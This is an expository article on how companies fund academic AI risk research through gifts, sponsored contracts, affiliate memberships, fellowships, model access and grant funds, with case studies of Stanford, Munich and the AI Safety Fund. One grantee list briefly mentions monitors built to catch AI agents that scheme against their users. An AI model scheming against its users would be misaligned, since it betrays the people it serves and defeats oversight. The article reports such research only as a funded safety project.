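# Corporate funding of academic AI risk research through sponsorship, internships and data access

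## What companies give to universities and what they hope to learn

Companies that build or use artificial intelligence fund some of the university research on AI risk, meaning how AI systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. This research includes work on alignment (making a system pursue what its designers and users intend), evaluation, misuse, bias, and effects on users and society. The most important funders are frontier AI companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Cloud providers, social media platforms and developers of self-driving cars also support such work. These companies provide money, internships, computing power, and access to models and data, partly because they hope close ties with universities will let them learn early about new risks.

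### Forms of support

A doctoral student who studies whether chatbots give worse advice to people in distress could receive support from several companies. One could pay the student's stipend through a fellowship, provide credits to run its chatbots, and share logs of the conversations under study. A second might give money to the supervisor's laboratory, and a third might take the student as a summer intern. These forms of support differ in who chooses the research question and in what the company gets back.

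A gift is money that a company gives to a university without a contractual claim to results. The company picks the recipient, often after a call for proposals on themes it chooses, and the professor decides how to spend the money. In return, the company gains goodwill and gets to know the laboratory. A sponsored research agreement binds both sides. The company pays for a defined project, its staff and the professor choose the research question together, and the contract gives the company agreed rights, such as progress reports, licences to inventions or early access to papers. Many contracts also provide for publication review, which lets the sponsor read a paper before it is published and request changes or a delay.

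In an affiliate programme, each company pays a university centre an annual fee, and the centre's professors decide how to use the pooled money. In return, the companies can attend events, meet staff and students, and have a say in research themes.

With a fellowship, the student stays at the university. The company pays the stipend and sometimes the tuition, chooses among the applicants, and usually leaves the topic to the student and supervisor. In return, it gets to know a promising researcher early. An intern is a temporary employee. The company pays the wage, sets or approves the project, and decides whether the results can be shared externally. It gets the intern's work and several months to judge whether to hire them.

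Credits are prepaid use of a company's models or computers, given in place of money. The company decides who qualifies, and its terms of use limit what researchers may do with a model, but researchers choose their own experiments within those limits. Credits cost the company less than their list price, and the resulting papers often examine its own products. Providing data may cost even less and gives the company more control. It chooses which records to release, in what form and to whom, and its staff sometimes run part of the analysis. In return, it gets a study of its product by people who have more credibility than its own employees and may have skills it lacks. Vanian (2021), in *Why business and academia need each other for better A.I.*, reported for Fortune that Argo AI, a Ford-backed self-driving car company that shut down in 2022, had opened its driving data to Carnegie Mellon University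 for these reasons.

The arrangements that bring company staff closest to the research, especially internships and sponsored projects, also tend to give the company the most say over it. A company that wants to learn from academics therefore has a reason to prefer the arrangements that leave them least independent.

### Why universities want the support

The most visible gap between companies and universities is in computing power. The 2025 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, an annual statistical survey, attributed nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024 to industry, up from about 60% for 2023. It estimated that training one of them, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, cost roughly $170 million. In April 2025, Microsoft wrote that it supports academic research that "might otherwise lag behind" corporate research for lack of resources. Its main example was $20 million in credits on Azure, its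 cloud service, for the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a US government program that provides computing power and data to academics and nonprofits.

By then Microsoft had made 38 grants under the scheme. If the whole $20 million had gone to those projects, each would have received about $526,000 of computing, or about 1/300 of the estimated cost of Llama. Most of the fields Microsoft listed for the grants, such as drug discovery, agriculture and earth sciences, have little to do with AI risk, though the list includes AI privacy, safety and security. A second Microsoft scheme, Accelerating Foundation Models Research, is more relevant to AI risk. It gives academics access to leading models through Azure, and one of its three stated goals is research on aligning AI with human values. Microsoft counted more than 300 papers from it and participants at 123 institutions in 19 countries.

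Few academics who study AI risks need to train a frontier model, so the cost of training one somewhat overstates their problem. They need to run experiments on existing models. For some questions, a paid account is enough. Others require a version with weaker safety filters or fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a small set of examples to change its behaviour. If the model is closed, only its developer can provide these.

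A university with enough money can rent computers, but it can't get a record of what millions of people typed into a chatbot unless the company agrees to share it. Company fellowships and internships also narrow the pay gap between academia and industry for a while, and through them students learn what they could earn if they left. In 2025, the US National Science Foundation's graduate fellowship carried a stipend of $37,000 a year, a small fraction of what a frontier AI company pays a research engineer.

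### The information argument

The information argument is the claim that close ties with universities let a company learn of new AI risks sooner or understand them better. To be a good reason for funding, it needs three things to be true:

1. Academics find risks that the company would miss or would find later.
2. A company with ties to those academics hears of the risks sooner, or understands them better, than a company that reads the published paper.
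3. The company then acts on what it has learned.

Any one of these can fail while the other two hold. People with different interests also tend to publish them separately.

Martial Hebert, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, argued in the interview with Vanian that self-driving car companies need universities to invent methods of testing, and that universities need the companies' data to do so. Engineers who certify a lift or a bridge can draw on "200 years of engineering science", he said, but for machine learning "we have basically none of that". A system's behaviour depends on its training data as well as its code, and the data can change in ways nobody predicts. As the dean of a school with many corporate partners, Hebert has an obvious interest in saying this, but his argument is specific and concerns methods for finding faults, which a company under pressure to ship a product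 may not develop for itself.

Academics have also exposed harms in companies' products. *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (Cihon, Schuett and Baum, 2021), a survey of how people inside and outside AI companies can influence them, cites work by the nonprofit Upturn with researchers at Northeastern University and the University of Southern California. The team produced evidence of illegal discrimination, already suspected by others, in how Facebook served housing advertisements. The case supports the claim that academics find harms, but not the claim about ties to companies, since the researchers worked with a nonprofit and not as Facebook's partners.

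Companies have large advantages in discovering AI risks. They have access to unreleased models, usage logs and incident reports, and they employ people to attack their systems before release. Academics seem most likely to contribute when the relevant expertise lies outside the company, as in psychiatry, labour markets or election law, or when a risk becomes visible only after someone combines the company's data with data from elsewhere.

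Computer scientists usually post their papers online for free as soon as they finish them, so a contact in the laboratory gives a company a head start of at most some months on a published result. That may still be very useful when companies release new models several times a year. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a public account of its safety practices, lists "open channels of communication" with AI researchers among the company's ways of monitoring released models. The stated purpose is to allow "informal reporting of potential issues or concerns". Researchers can report a problem this way before they publish a paper on it, or even if they never do.

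The theory behind the claim that university ties help a company understand a risk better comes from the study of innovation. In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal asked why some firms profit from publicly available knowledge while their competitors do not. They defined absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. They argued that this ability depends mostly on what the firm's people already know. Someone who has never worked on a related problem may read a paper without seeing why its result matters or how to use it.

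On Cohen and Levinthal's account, a firm's own research produces both new findings and the capacity to learn from others, so a firm may sensibly pay for basic research whose results it cannot keep to itself. This capacity builds up over time, and a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may later fail to notice new developments in it. The capacity also depends on communication inside the firm as well as on clever individuals, because somebody has to follow outside work and explain it to the colleagues who build the products. Cohen and Levinthal tested part of this account on data from American manufacturers and found that firms' research spending responded to how much they could learn from outside and how difficult the learning was.

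Applied to AI risk, the theory only partly supports the information argument. It suggests that a company needs its own researchers in alignment, bias or user wellbeing before it can learn much from ties to a university, and that it will learn very little from giving money without working with the researchers. Joint projects and internships should do better, because people who work side by side share the failed experiments and hunches that never reach a paper. But a company with a strong safety team might understand most published work without funding any of it, so ties add most where the knowledge is hard to write down.

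In Microsoft's AI & Society Fellows programme, for example, 24 outside experts from universities and industry joined Microsoft researchers in 13 collaborations. One of these produced a framework, drawn from the social sciences, for measuring vague qualities of AI systems, in which researchers define the concept carefully before choosing a test. Microsoft's Sociotechnical Alignment Center, an in-house research team, then extended the framework in further papers. This is roughly what Cohen and Levinthal meant by absorption, since an internal group was able to take up an outside idea and develop it. Microsoft does not name a product that changed as a result.

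Finally, a company must act on what it learns, and knowing about a risk does not guarantee that it will. Microsoft reports that studies of people who turn to chatbots for emotional support shaped the early guidance that one of its policy teams gives to engineers, although it presents those studies as the work of its own research staff. Cihon, Schuett and Baum recount that Google fired Timnit Gebru, the co-lead of its Ethical AI team, after a disagreement over a paper critical of its research on large language models. Google described her departure as a resignation. The company had received the criticism from its own employee before the public saw it, and the first result was a dispute over whether to publish it.

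### What governments have asked for

Governments have pressed companies to support outside research, mostly without requiring it. The fullest early statement is the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published on 27 October 2023, five days before the UK's AI Safety Summit. It describes frontier companies as "gatekeepers to information that is critical for research on AI risks", who it says therefore have a particular responsibility to help others do the research.

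The government's document suggests that companies could work with outside researchers on the social effects of their systems, such as unemployment or misinformation. They could combine their data with data from third parties such as internet platforms, using privacy-enhancing technologies to protect confidential records. Companies could also provide "the necessary infrastructure and compute", and could reserve fine-tuning and looser content filters for verified users, including universities. The government wanted a transparent and fair application process for access to restricted systems, and it warned specifically against "withholding access based on previous or expected criticism". The arrangement is vulnerable to this because the company that grants access is also the subject of the research.

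The UK government also anticipated the information argument. It recommended that companies' risk assessments include what they learn from exchanges with "industry, academia and government", and that studies of social effects inform those assessments. The government presented these recommendations as a potential menu, not as policy that companies must enact.

In 2023, the Group of Seven (G7) countries began the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025, the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, launched a questionnaire on what companies do to follow the code. The first round brought 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* sets out the questionnaire's seven parts, one of which deals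 with research. In that part, the OECD asks how a company advances "research and investment" in safety, fairness, interpretability and related fields, and whether it joins collaborations that support them. In another part, the OECD asks whether the company uses "external independent expertise" to identify risks. The OECD does not ask for sums of money, the terms on which outside researchers may publish, or an example of a risk identified through a university.

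The answers of April 2025 reflect this latitude. Google pointed to its Academic Research Awards and the AI Safety Fund, a grant scheme it founded with other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Google wrote that the fund is meant to let researchers "better evaluate and understand frontier systems". OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) lists grants, fellowships and partnerships with academic laboratories "to co-develop methods, benchmarks, and evaluations". But when asked about research collaborations, OpenAI only referred to an earlier answer, which concerns watermarks and labels for AI-generated content. The company was more forthcoming about economic risks. It expected engagement with independent academics, among others, to "further our understanding of how AI can be used to benefit humanity", and acknowledged that much of its joint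 research was at a preliminary stage.

Anthropic answered the research questions only by referring readers to its Transparency Hub. In the July 2026 version of that page, Anthropic says it partners with academic researchers and "may fund third-party evaluations", and elsewhere that it offers researchers free credits for its model Claude. The line about academics is under the heading "Information Sharing on Risks", which comes close to the information argument, though the company does not say who shares information with whom.

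These reports are companies' descriptions of themselves, which the OECD publishes in full without checking. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study for the think tank Brookings, recommended stronger verification and a clearer idea of who the reports are for. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have since filed new reports, which the OECD published in October 2026.

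In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The seventh commitment was to prioritize research on the risks AI poses to society, including by "advancing AI safety research". *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is an outside check on these promises. The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence that the companies themselves had made public by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company independently, and the whole team settled disagreements.

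The average company satisfied 53% of the indicators, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average was 55% on the commitment to research on societal risks, and only Google earned full marks. Twelve of the 16 companies received the point for advancing AI safety research; Adobe, Inflection, Palantir and Stability AI did not. Wang and colleagues found the wording of this commitment so vague that they gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if a company's other conduct worked against the commitment. A zero may mean that a company did the work but published nothing about it. The point for safety research also doesn't indicate how much of that research, if any, took place at universities.

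Wang and colleagues also found that companies scored an average of just 34% on the commitment to encourage third parties to report faults, and half scored zero. They connect this with earlier research on company policies, which found that unclear legal protection can discourage outsiders from testing AI systems and reporting what they find. A company can fund a university laboratory and still deter other outsiders from reporting more serious problems.

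### Other motives

Companies would have reasons to fund universities even if they learned nothing about risk, and recruitment is probably the most obvious. Amazon, Apple, Google, Facebook and Bosch had AI or engineering hubs in Pittsburgh in 2021, and Vanian reports that they were there partly to work with local universities. Partnership can turn into hiring, as it did when Uber, which began as a partner of Carnegie Mellon, hired away several of its professors and researchers in 2015. Hebert played down the loss as small compared with the number the university employed.

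Another motive is reputation. Cihon, Schuett and Baum note the concern that published ethics principles can make a company look public-spirited without changing its conduct, and a well-publicised research grant could do the same. Cloud credits can also bring in business, since students who learn on one company's cloud may keep using it at work.

Influence on regulation is harder to observe. Cihon, Schuett and Baum describe how an industry's best practices can acquire legal weight when lawmakers set broad principles, industry standards fill in the details, and regulators or courts accept compliance with those standards as sufficient. Such standards draw on research into how to evaluate AI systems, so a company that funds this research may help to shape the tests it will later have to pass. A company can also cite its support for outside research as evidence that voluntary measures work and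 that legislation is not yet needed.

These motives are compatible with the information argument, and a single grant can serve all of them, but they affect which risks a company is likely to hear about. Cihon, Schuett and Baum, who count universities among nonprofit organisations, warn that money from AI companies can create conflicts of interest, meaning ties that could bias a researcher's judgement. They also distinguish cooperative work, which companies broadly support, from adversarial work, which pushes companies where they do not want to go. They argue that cooperative work tends to stay within what companies are willing to support. If so, a company that relies on the researchers it funds will hear least about the risks it would rather not discuss.

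## Company membership of the Stanford Center for AI Safety

The Stanford Center for AI Safety is a research centre in Stanford University's School of Engineering, and companies can join it for an annual fee. It is separate from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit best known for its 2023 statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. The Stanford centre has more than 16 affiliated professors from seven departments and over 30 graduate students. Much of their work is on physical machines, such as self-driving cars, aircraft and surgical robots, and on ways to prove mathematically that a neural network behaves as intended. Some study large language models. One affiliate, the psychiatrist Nina Vasan, has developed tests of how safely chatbots deal with users' mental health.

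The Stanford Center for AI Safety's prospectus for companies, *Industry Partnership & Membership Program* (2026), listed three corporate members: Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks; the consultancy Accenture; and NRI. The centre's other sponsors included Ford, Siemens, IBM, two US government agencies and two philanthropic funders. No frontier AI company was listed, although Google belongs to a separate programme at the Stanford AI Lab. The scheme therefore shows mainly what companies that use AI can get from a university.

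### What the fee buys

The Stanford Center for AI Safety publishes its membership fees on its *Industry Affiliates Program* page, and each membership level includes the benefits of the one below it.

| Level | Fee per year | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Supporter | $50,000 | A twice-yearly speaker series, an annual summit, online talks, display of the company's logo, a discount on some executive courses |
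| Associate | $150,000 | Access to students for recruitment, a yearly meeting with faculty, engagement with one research theme, a spotlight at the summit, the right to nominate speakers for the online talks |
| Strategic | $300,000 | Faculty meetings twice a year, a second research theme, contact with several research groups, named support for research or a scholar, recognition in the summit's keynote |

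An Associate or Strategic member can pay another $75,000 to send an employee to Stanford as a visiting scholar. The centre would like companies to stay for three years so that research has steady funding, but membership comes up for renewal every year.

A company that buys the top level and sends one visitor pays $375,000 a year, or $1.125 million over three years. Stanford does not price the benefits separately, but the steps between levels give a rough idea of what each kind costs. Publicity is the cheapest, since the logo comes with the $50,000 membership. Access to students starts at $150,000. For another $150,000, the company mostly gets more contact with researchers, along with its name on a project or scholar and a mention in the keynote.

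The talks and the summit add little to the case that membership gives a company useful information, because staff could read most of the same research for free. Meetings with professors are more useful because an engineer can ask which approaches failed, or describe an odd fault and find out whether anyone has seen it before. The research themes should help for the same reason, provided the company sends people who understand the work.

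The visiting scholar probably brings the most knowledge into the company. An employee who spends a year in a Stanford laboratory should add to what Cohen and Levinthal called the company's absorptive capacity. The $75,000 fee is a fifth of the total bill, though the company also loses the employee's time. A recruit can bring in knowledge too, but only after being hired, and the company might have hired the same student without joining.

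The publicity gives the company no information. The centre promotes it under the heading "brand positioning" and tells companies that the association signals their commitment to responsible AI "to regulators, customers, and the public". A company can buy much of that signal with the lowest level of membership, which includes no arranged meeting with a researcher. The prospectus gives no example of a member that discovered a risk through the programme or changed a product because of one.

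### Stanford's rules for affiliate programmes

The centre promises to share all results of member-funded research with every member and the general public, and to release its software as open source. The first promise follows from university policy. Stanford University's *Establishment of Industrial Affiliates and Related Membership-Supported Programs* (2019) requires every affiliate programme to give non-members the same results in "an open and timely manner". If a programme posts results on a password-protected members' website, it must give the public access too. According to an older Stanford summary of the rules, the university "does not permit secrecy in research". Members receive no special rights to inventions.

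Members pay for conversation with researchers. They get no exclusive knowledge of results, because a competitor that pays nothing can read the same papers. Stanford University tells companies that affiliate programmes offer "a window into research", which fairly describes the benefit and its limits.

The rules also restrict how far members can steer the work. Companies may make suggestions, but the faculty choose the topics, methods and participants. According to Stanford University's *Guidelines*, no company may direct its fee to a particular professor. A member that gives extra money can ask for it to support one area or one named professor, but the programme's director decides how to use it. The company can't attach a statement of work or demand deliverables. Similarly, visiting scholars may not carry out a defined project for their employer while at Stanford.

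This is hard to reconcile with the centre's sales pitch, which offers "direct influence on research direction" and says that top-level members work with faculty to define flagship projects addressing the members' most pressing safety problems. The two are compatible if the company only proposes projects and the professors can refuse. But losing one of its three listed corporate members at renewal would hurt the centre, so professors have a reason to favour members' suggestions. An earlier version of the membership scheme also gave the highest-paying members a seat on the board of advisors, which the current list of benefits doesn't include.

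Openness protects the public but makes some of the most valuable exchanges difficult. A truck company, for example, might want the centre's help to understand its private records of near-misses. Stanford discourages confidentiality agreements where a researcher without access to the confidential data could not participate fully in the project. Professors who visit a member's offices under the programme must share the information, data and results of the visit with all members and the public, so a careful company lawyer would advise against showing them an undisclosed fault. The programme is therefore better suited to spreading general methods for finding risks than to investigating a particular company's problems.

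After an internal audit in 2005, Arthur Bienenstock, then Stanford's dean of research, told colleagues in *Industrial Affiliates Program Revisions* (2006) that the requirement for the dean to approve each programme had "not been uniformly followed". Programmes must now apply for renewal every year and declare any other ties between their professors and member companies, such as consulting work or shares.

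Other universities offer members more. UIDP, an association of universities and companies, gives advice on setting up membership schemes in its *Corporate Affiliate Programs Guide* (2017), which describes a range from simple programmes that resemble gifts to large ones that let members see research before publication. The GenAI Center at the University of California, Santa Cruz, offers some members early access to selected results, the right to propose projects and 50 or more hours of consultation with faculty a year, according to its *Affiliates* page. It also promises industrial members a licence to use any invention it creates. A company that wants early access to research would learn more there than at Stanford, but outsiders would have to wait for some of the results.

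### The clauses of a sponsored research agreement

Stanford tells companies and professors who want to work together on a specific project to sign a sponsored research agreement. For example, a maker of delivery robots might pay a university laboratory to measure how well its robots detect pedestrians in the rain. If the students notice six months in that the robots often miss people in wheelchairs, whatever the weather, what happens next depends largely on the contract.

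The statement of work defines the scope, the budget and the reports due, none of which an affiliate programme has. In the example, the contract covers rain, so the company has no duty to fund a study of wheelchairs or supply more data for one. The professor can usually pursue the question with other money. A contract's scope rarely stops anyone from publishing a finding, but it can keep a worrying hint from being investigated enough to confirm it.

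Overhead is the university's charge for buildings, administration and other shared costs. Stanford takes an infrastructure charge from gifts and affiliate fees, but American universities usually charge a much higher rate on sponsored research, often more than half of most direct costs. At 55% of all direct costs, a $300,000 contract would leave about $194,000 for the research. This clause gives the sponsor no control over results, but it gives both sides a reason to call the money a gift.

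The university normally owns inventions made by its staff, and the sponsor gets a limited time to negotiate a licence, sometimes an exclusive one. If the students invent a better detector, the company may be able to keep it from competitors. The observation that the existing robots miss wheelchair users isn't an invention, so this clause doesn't let the company control it.

Publication review is a more likely source of delay. American universities commonly give a sponsor 30 to 60 days to read a manuscript, remove its own confidential information and identify anything it might want to patent. If it finds something, it can often ask for a further delay to file the application. Universities that value openness refuse to give the sponsor a veto, and Stanford applies its principles of openness and publication to sponsored research as well as affiliate programmes. A three-month delay still matters,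 however, if the robots are operating on pavements every day.

The confidentiality clause can do more lasting damage. If the contract treats the company's test footage and failure rates as confidential, the company can insist that the paper omit them. The students may then be able to publish their conclusion but not the evidence for it. A university can reduce this danger by defining confidential information narrowly and explicitly excluding the project's results.

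Contracts often also let the sponsor end the project early if it gives a month or more of notice and pays the costs the university has already committed to. A company that dislikes the wheelchair finding could use this to stop the work before the students have enough data to be sure of it, without objecting to anything in the manuscript.

The information argument can nonetheless apply better to these contracts than to a membership, because the company can show researchers private data, ask about its own product and receive reports before the public does. In the example, the company would hear about the wheelchair problem within weeks, but the same terms would make it easier to keep the problem secret.

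### Whether companies lock up the inventions they fund

The best-known evidence on whether sponsors hoard what they pay for comes from patents and licences. In March 2014, Brian Wright, Kyriakos Drivas, Zhen Lei and Stephen Merrill published an analysis in *Nature* of two decades of University of California records. They examined 12,516 inventions and the related licences from nine campuses and three associated national laboratories, according to a press release, *Corporate-funded academic inventions spur increased innovation, analysis says* (2014). The Conversation reported that nearly 1,500 of the inventions had at least some private funding.

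IEEE Spectrum reported that industry-funded inventions were no more likely than federally funded ones to end up under exclusive licences, which suggests that sponsors were not locking up research. Industry-funded inventions also led to patents and licences more often, and later patents cited them more. SSTI, a US nonprofit that follows innovation policy, reported that 29% of industry-funded inventions led to licences. It gave two figures for federally funded inventions, 22% and 26%, without explaining the difference.

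Companies may choose projects that are closer to a product, while the government pays for more basic work, so the higher rate does not show that company money makes research more useful. Lei also cautioned, in remarks published by Penn State, that results might differ at other institutions. The University of California is large and prestigious, and a smaller university may have less power to resist a sponsor's terms. The finding on exclusive licences is narrower, but it comes from a large sample and contradicts what many experts had assumed.

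The study by Wright and colleagues is much weaker evidence about AI risk research. It covered inventions that researchers had disclosed to their university, and a finding that a chatbot gives dangerous advice or a robot fails to see wheelchairs seldom leads to a patent. If a sponsor delayed such a paper, or ended the project before anyone wrote it, the records would not show it, so the study could have had the same results even if this happened often. The researchers warned against using their results to relax oversight, particularly of product trials. As FoodNavigator's *Can industry-backed academic inventions spur increased innovation?* (2014) reported, they noted that tobacco, food and pharmaceutical companies had manipulated research questions and suppressed unfavourable findings. Statistical comparisons of studies by funding source address that problem more directly.

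### Facebook's gift to the Technical University of Munich

A single company can also pay for a whole institute. In January 2019, Facebook promised $7.5 million over five years for an Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, Facebook's director of applied machine learning, announced the gift in *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute* (2019). It came to $1.5 million a year, four times the price of a top-level Stanford membership with one visitor. In its own announcement, TUM quoted Quiñonero Candela as saying that AI raises complex problems "which industry alone cannot answer", and said that Facebook was supporting the institute "without further specifications".

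Critics doubted Facebook's motives and the institute's independence. The German news site netzpolitik.org, in *Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, called the gift successful marketing. In Times Higher Education's *Facebook-funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions* (2019), Virginia Dignum of Delft University of Technology warned universities about "ethics washing", in which companies try to stave off regulation by claiming to act ethically. She added that she did not know enough about the Munich institute to judge it. Raja Chatila, a robotics researcher in Paris, welcomed industry money for ethics research but said it should not serve as "absolution".

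Christoph Lütge, the business ethics professor chosen to lead the institute, replied that written statements left it "entirely free" to spend the money on any research it liked. No Facebook employee would sit on its advisory board. Because the money would pay for temporary doctoral and postdoctoral researchers instead of permanent professors, he said, the institute would be under less pressure to secure more funding and have less reason to avoid annoying Facebook. Lütge saw nothing wrong with a company improving its reputation if the research also made algorithms fairer or safer. But he said Facebook could not just hand over the money and ignore the findings.

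The Bavarian government accepted the university's assurances. In July 2019 the state's science ministry told parliament that any influence by Facebook was impossible, but acknowledged that it did not have the exact text of the contract (Bayerischer Landtag, *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 16./17./18. Juli 2019*, 2019). When the institute opened that October, the IEAI's announcement, *TUM Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence officially opened*, again described the €6.5 million gift as free of any conditions.

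Two months later, the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported leaked terms of the agreement. Facebook could stop funding the institute at any time after the first payment, and Lütge had to lead it unless Facebook approved someone else. In *Kooperation zwischen der Technischen Universität München und Facebook*, Verena Osgyan (2019), a Green member of the Bavarian parliament, asked the government whether Facebook could withhold instalments without giving a reason and whether the university needed written permission to change how it used the money. She also asked whether a separate research agreement obliged the university to work exclusively with Facebook on augmented and virtual reality. Such an obligation would extend Facebook's influence at the university well beyond the ethics institute.

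The reported terms contradict the claim that there were no conditions, although Lütge may have been right that he could study what he liked, since they did not let Facebook choose a research topic or block a paper. A funder that can stop paying and has a say over the director doesn't need to give instructions, because everyone at the institute knows what it could do. The terms also weaken Lütge's point about temporary staff, since doctoral students on short contracts have the most to lose if a payment doesn't arrive. At Stanford, a company can also leave at the annual renewal, but it has no say over who runs the centre, and other members and public agencies pay part of the costs.

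The Munich institute, IEAI, has outlasted the five-year gift and now describes its funding as a mix of money from companies, research agencies, the university and the Bavarian government. It lists Meta, Facebook's parent company, among its past and current supporters and partners, alongside Fujitsu, IBM and the insurer Munich Re. In one round of grants, IEAI awarded more than €1.3 million over three years to seven projects, on subjects including AI's effect on behaviour and its use in education, law, mining and city transport. The institute does not name any change that Facebook made in response to its research.

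## Research grants from the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project

Companies also pay for AI risk research through grant funds, which invite proposals and support the best. In some funds, the company's own staff pick the winners. In others, a government agency picks them and the company only adds money. This is an example of arm's-length selection, in which someone other than the company chooses the projects.

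### OpenAI's in-house grants

In December 2023, OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, offered $10 million for research on keeping AI systems safe once they are more capable than people. According to OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, academic laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline.

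The grants were part of the work of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company had set up that July. The call listed weak-to-strong generalisation as its first theme, meaning whether a strong model can learn to behave well from a weaker supervisor who makes mistakes. The team released its own first paper on this question at the same time as the call. Professors who wanted the money therefore had a good reason to work on the team's problem. This is a sensible way to recruit help, and the team was probably well placed to recognise a good proposal. But OpenAI's announcement included no promise to name the recipients and no rule on publishing results.

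Five months later, in May 2024, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, and the company dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike complained publicly that safety had taken second place to products, and soon joined Anthropic. Researchers who had already received their grants could continue, but the people at OpenAI who had asked for the work had left or moved to other work. In Cohen and Levinthal's terms, OpenAI had broken up the group best able to absorb the outside knowledge it had paid for.

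OpenAI still picks projects itself when it funds research on its users. In *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025), it offered up to $2 million and asked for results that could inform its own safety work. A panel of internal researchers and experts chose from more than 1,000 proposals.

In *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*, Matias and Epps (2025), two academics who study technology and psychology, used this programme as their main example of "grantwashing". They define it as giving small, well-publicised grants to research that is likely to fail because the company withholds what the researchers need. OpenAI offered between $5,000 and $100,000 per project, while the median research project grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health in 2024 was $642,918. It also did not offer records of how people use ChatGPT, which Matias and Epps thought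 would help most. They report that, in their own research, bereaved families who blame a technology company have refused to talk to scientists who take its money. If so, taking a grant can cut a researcher off from some of the best evidence of harm.

Matias and Epps go too far when they write that such underfunded studies "inevitably" produce inconclusive results. OpenAI's call asked for work such as test sets, scoring guides and studies of the slang people use for mental illness, and $100,000 can pay for a good version of any of these. It can't pay for a long study of vulnerable patients, and no amount of funding can substitute for the usage records.

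### The AI Safety Fund

In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund with four philanthropic donors: Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, and the Packard and McGovern foundations. The four companies had founded the Frontier Model Forum, their industry association, a few months earlier. The forum's *AI Safety Fund* page gives a total of more than $10 million but does not list each donor's share. Some of the philanthropic donors have ties to the industry. Schmidt Sciences is the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, and Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021.

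The founders gave the money to the Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, to administer independently. Meridian began the first round in April 2024, and only invited researchers could take part. They were to develop new ways to evaluate the capabilities and risks of frontier models, including red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. The Frontier Model Forum's announcement, *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, included no names or sums. Meridian said it would publish the list of recipients that July and make the results public.

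The AI Safety Fund pays only for research on deployed versions of models, meaning those already in use. A grant therefore doesn't give academics access to unreleased models, and companies can't use the fund to have academics look for faults before a launch. One advantage for researchers is that they don't need a company's permission to study a model that is on public sale.

For the second round, the fund issued open calls in late 2024 on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) and synthetic content. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, published in December 2025, lists eleven recipients, who had received more than $5 million in total, an average of about $455,000 each. The fund chose them from over 100 proposals, so at most 11% succeeded.

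Only four of the eleven recipients are universities:

- The California Institute of Technology is working on AI that detects dangerous proteins designed to mimic others.
- Morgan State University is comparing how well people carry out cybersecurity tasks with and without AI tools.
- The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign is evaluating the cybersecurity risks of AI agents that can operate a computer.
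- The University of Toronto is studying how punishment for bad behaviour works in groups of AI agents.

The other seven are nonprofits and companies, including Apollo Research and SecureBio. Apollo Research is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users, and SecureBio tests whether agents could do tasks that enable large-scale harm. If every grant were of average size, universities would have received about $1.8 million. A fund that companies describe as support for independent research can therefore do little for academic research, even when universities compete on equal terms. Specialist organisations often have engineers on staff and can start at once, while a professor may first have to recruit a student.

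By the time of the announcement, the fund had lost its independent administrator, Meridian, which said in June 2025 that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, now directly manages the fund, whose main purpose is to test the companies' models.

The fund issued its calls for the second round while Meridian was still in charge, and several of the projects could embarrass a developer, so the takeover does not mean that the round favoured the companies. The Illinois team, for example, could find that a popular agent is good at breaking into computers. But the Forum described the selection only as "a rigorous review process" and did not name the reviewers. Under Meridian, a company that disliked a proposal would have had to persuade an outside body to reject it, whereas the fund's staff now work for an organisation that the companies fund and govern.

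The change matters most for the remaining money, which the Forum intends to spend on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks". Whoever decides what counts as a bottleneck will settle much of the research question before any professor applies. Company safety teams may well know where the bottlenecks are, and a narrow call could produce more useful results than a broad one. But it will also produce fewer unexpected findings, which a company needs from outsiders if it wants to learn of risks it has missed.

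### An application to the Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body in the British government's technology department, launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million from governments, philanthropists and companies. This was a large sum for the field. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder and Transformer's main backer, had paid for about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects the year before.

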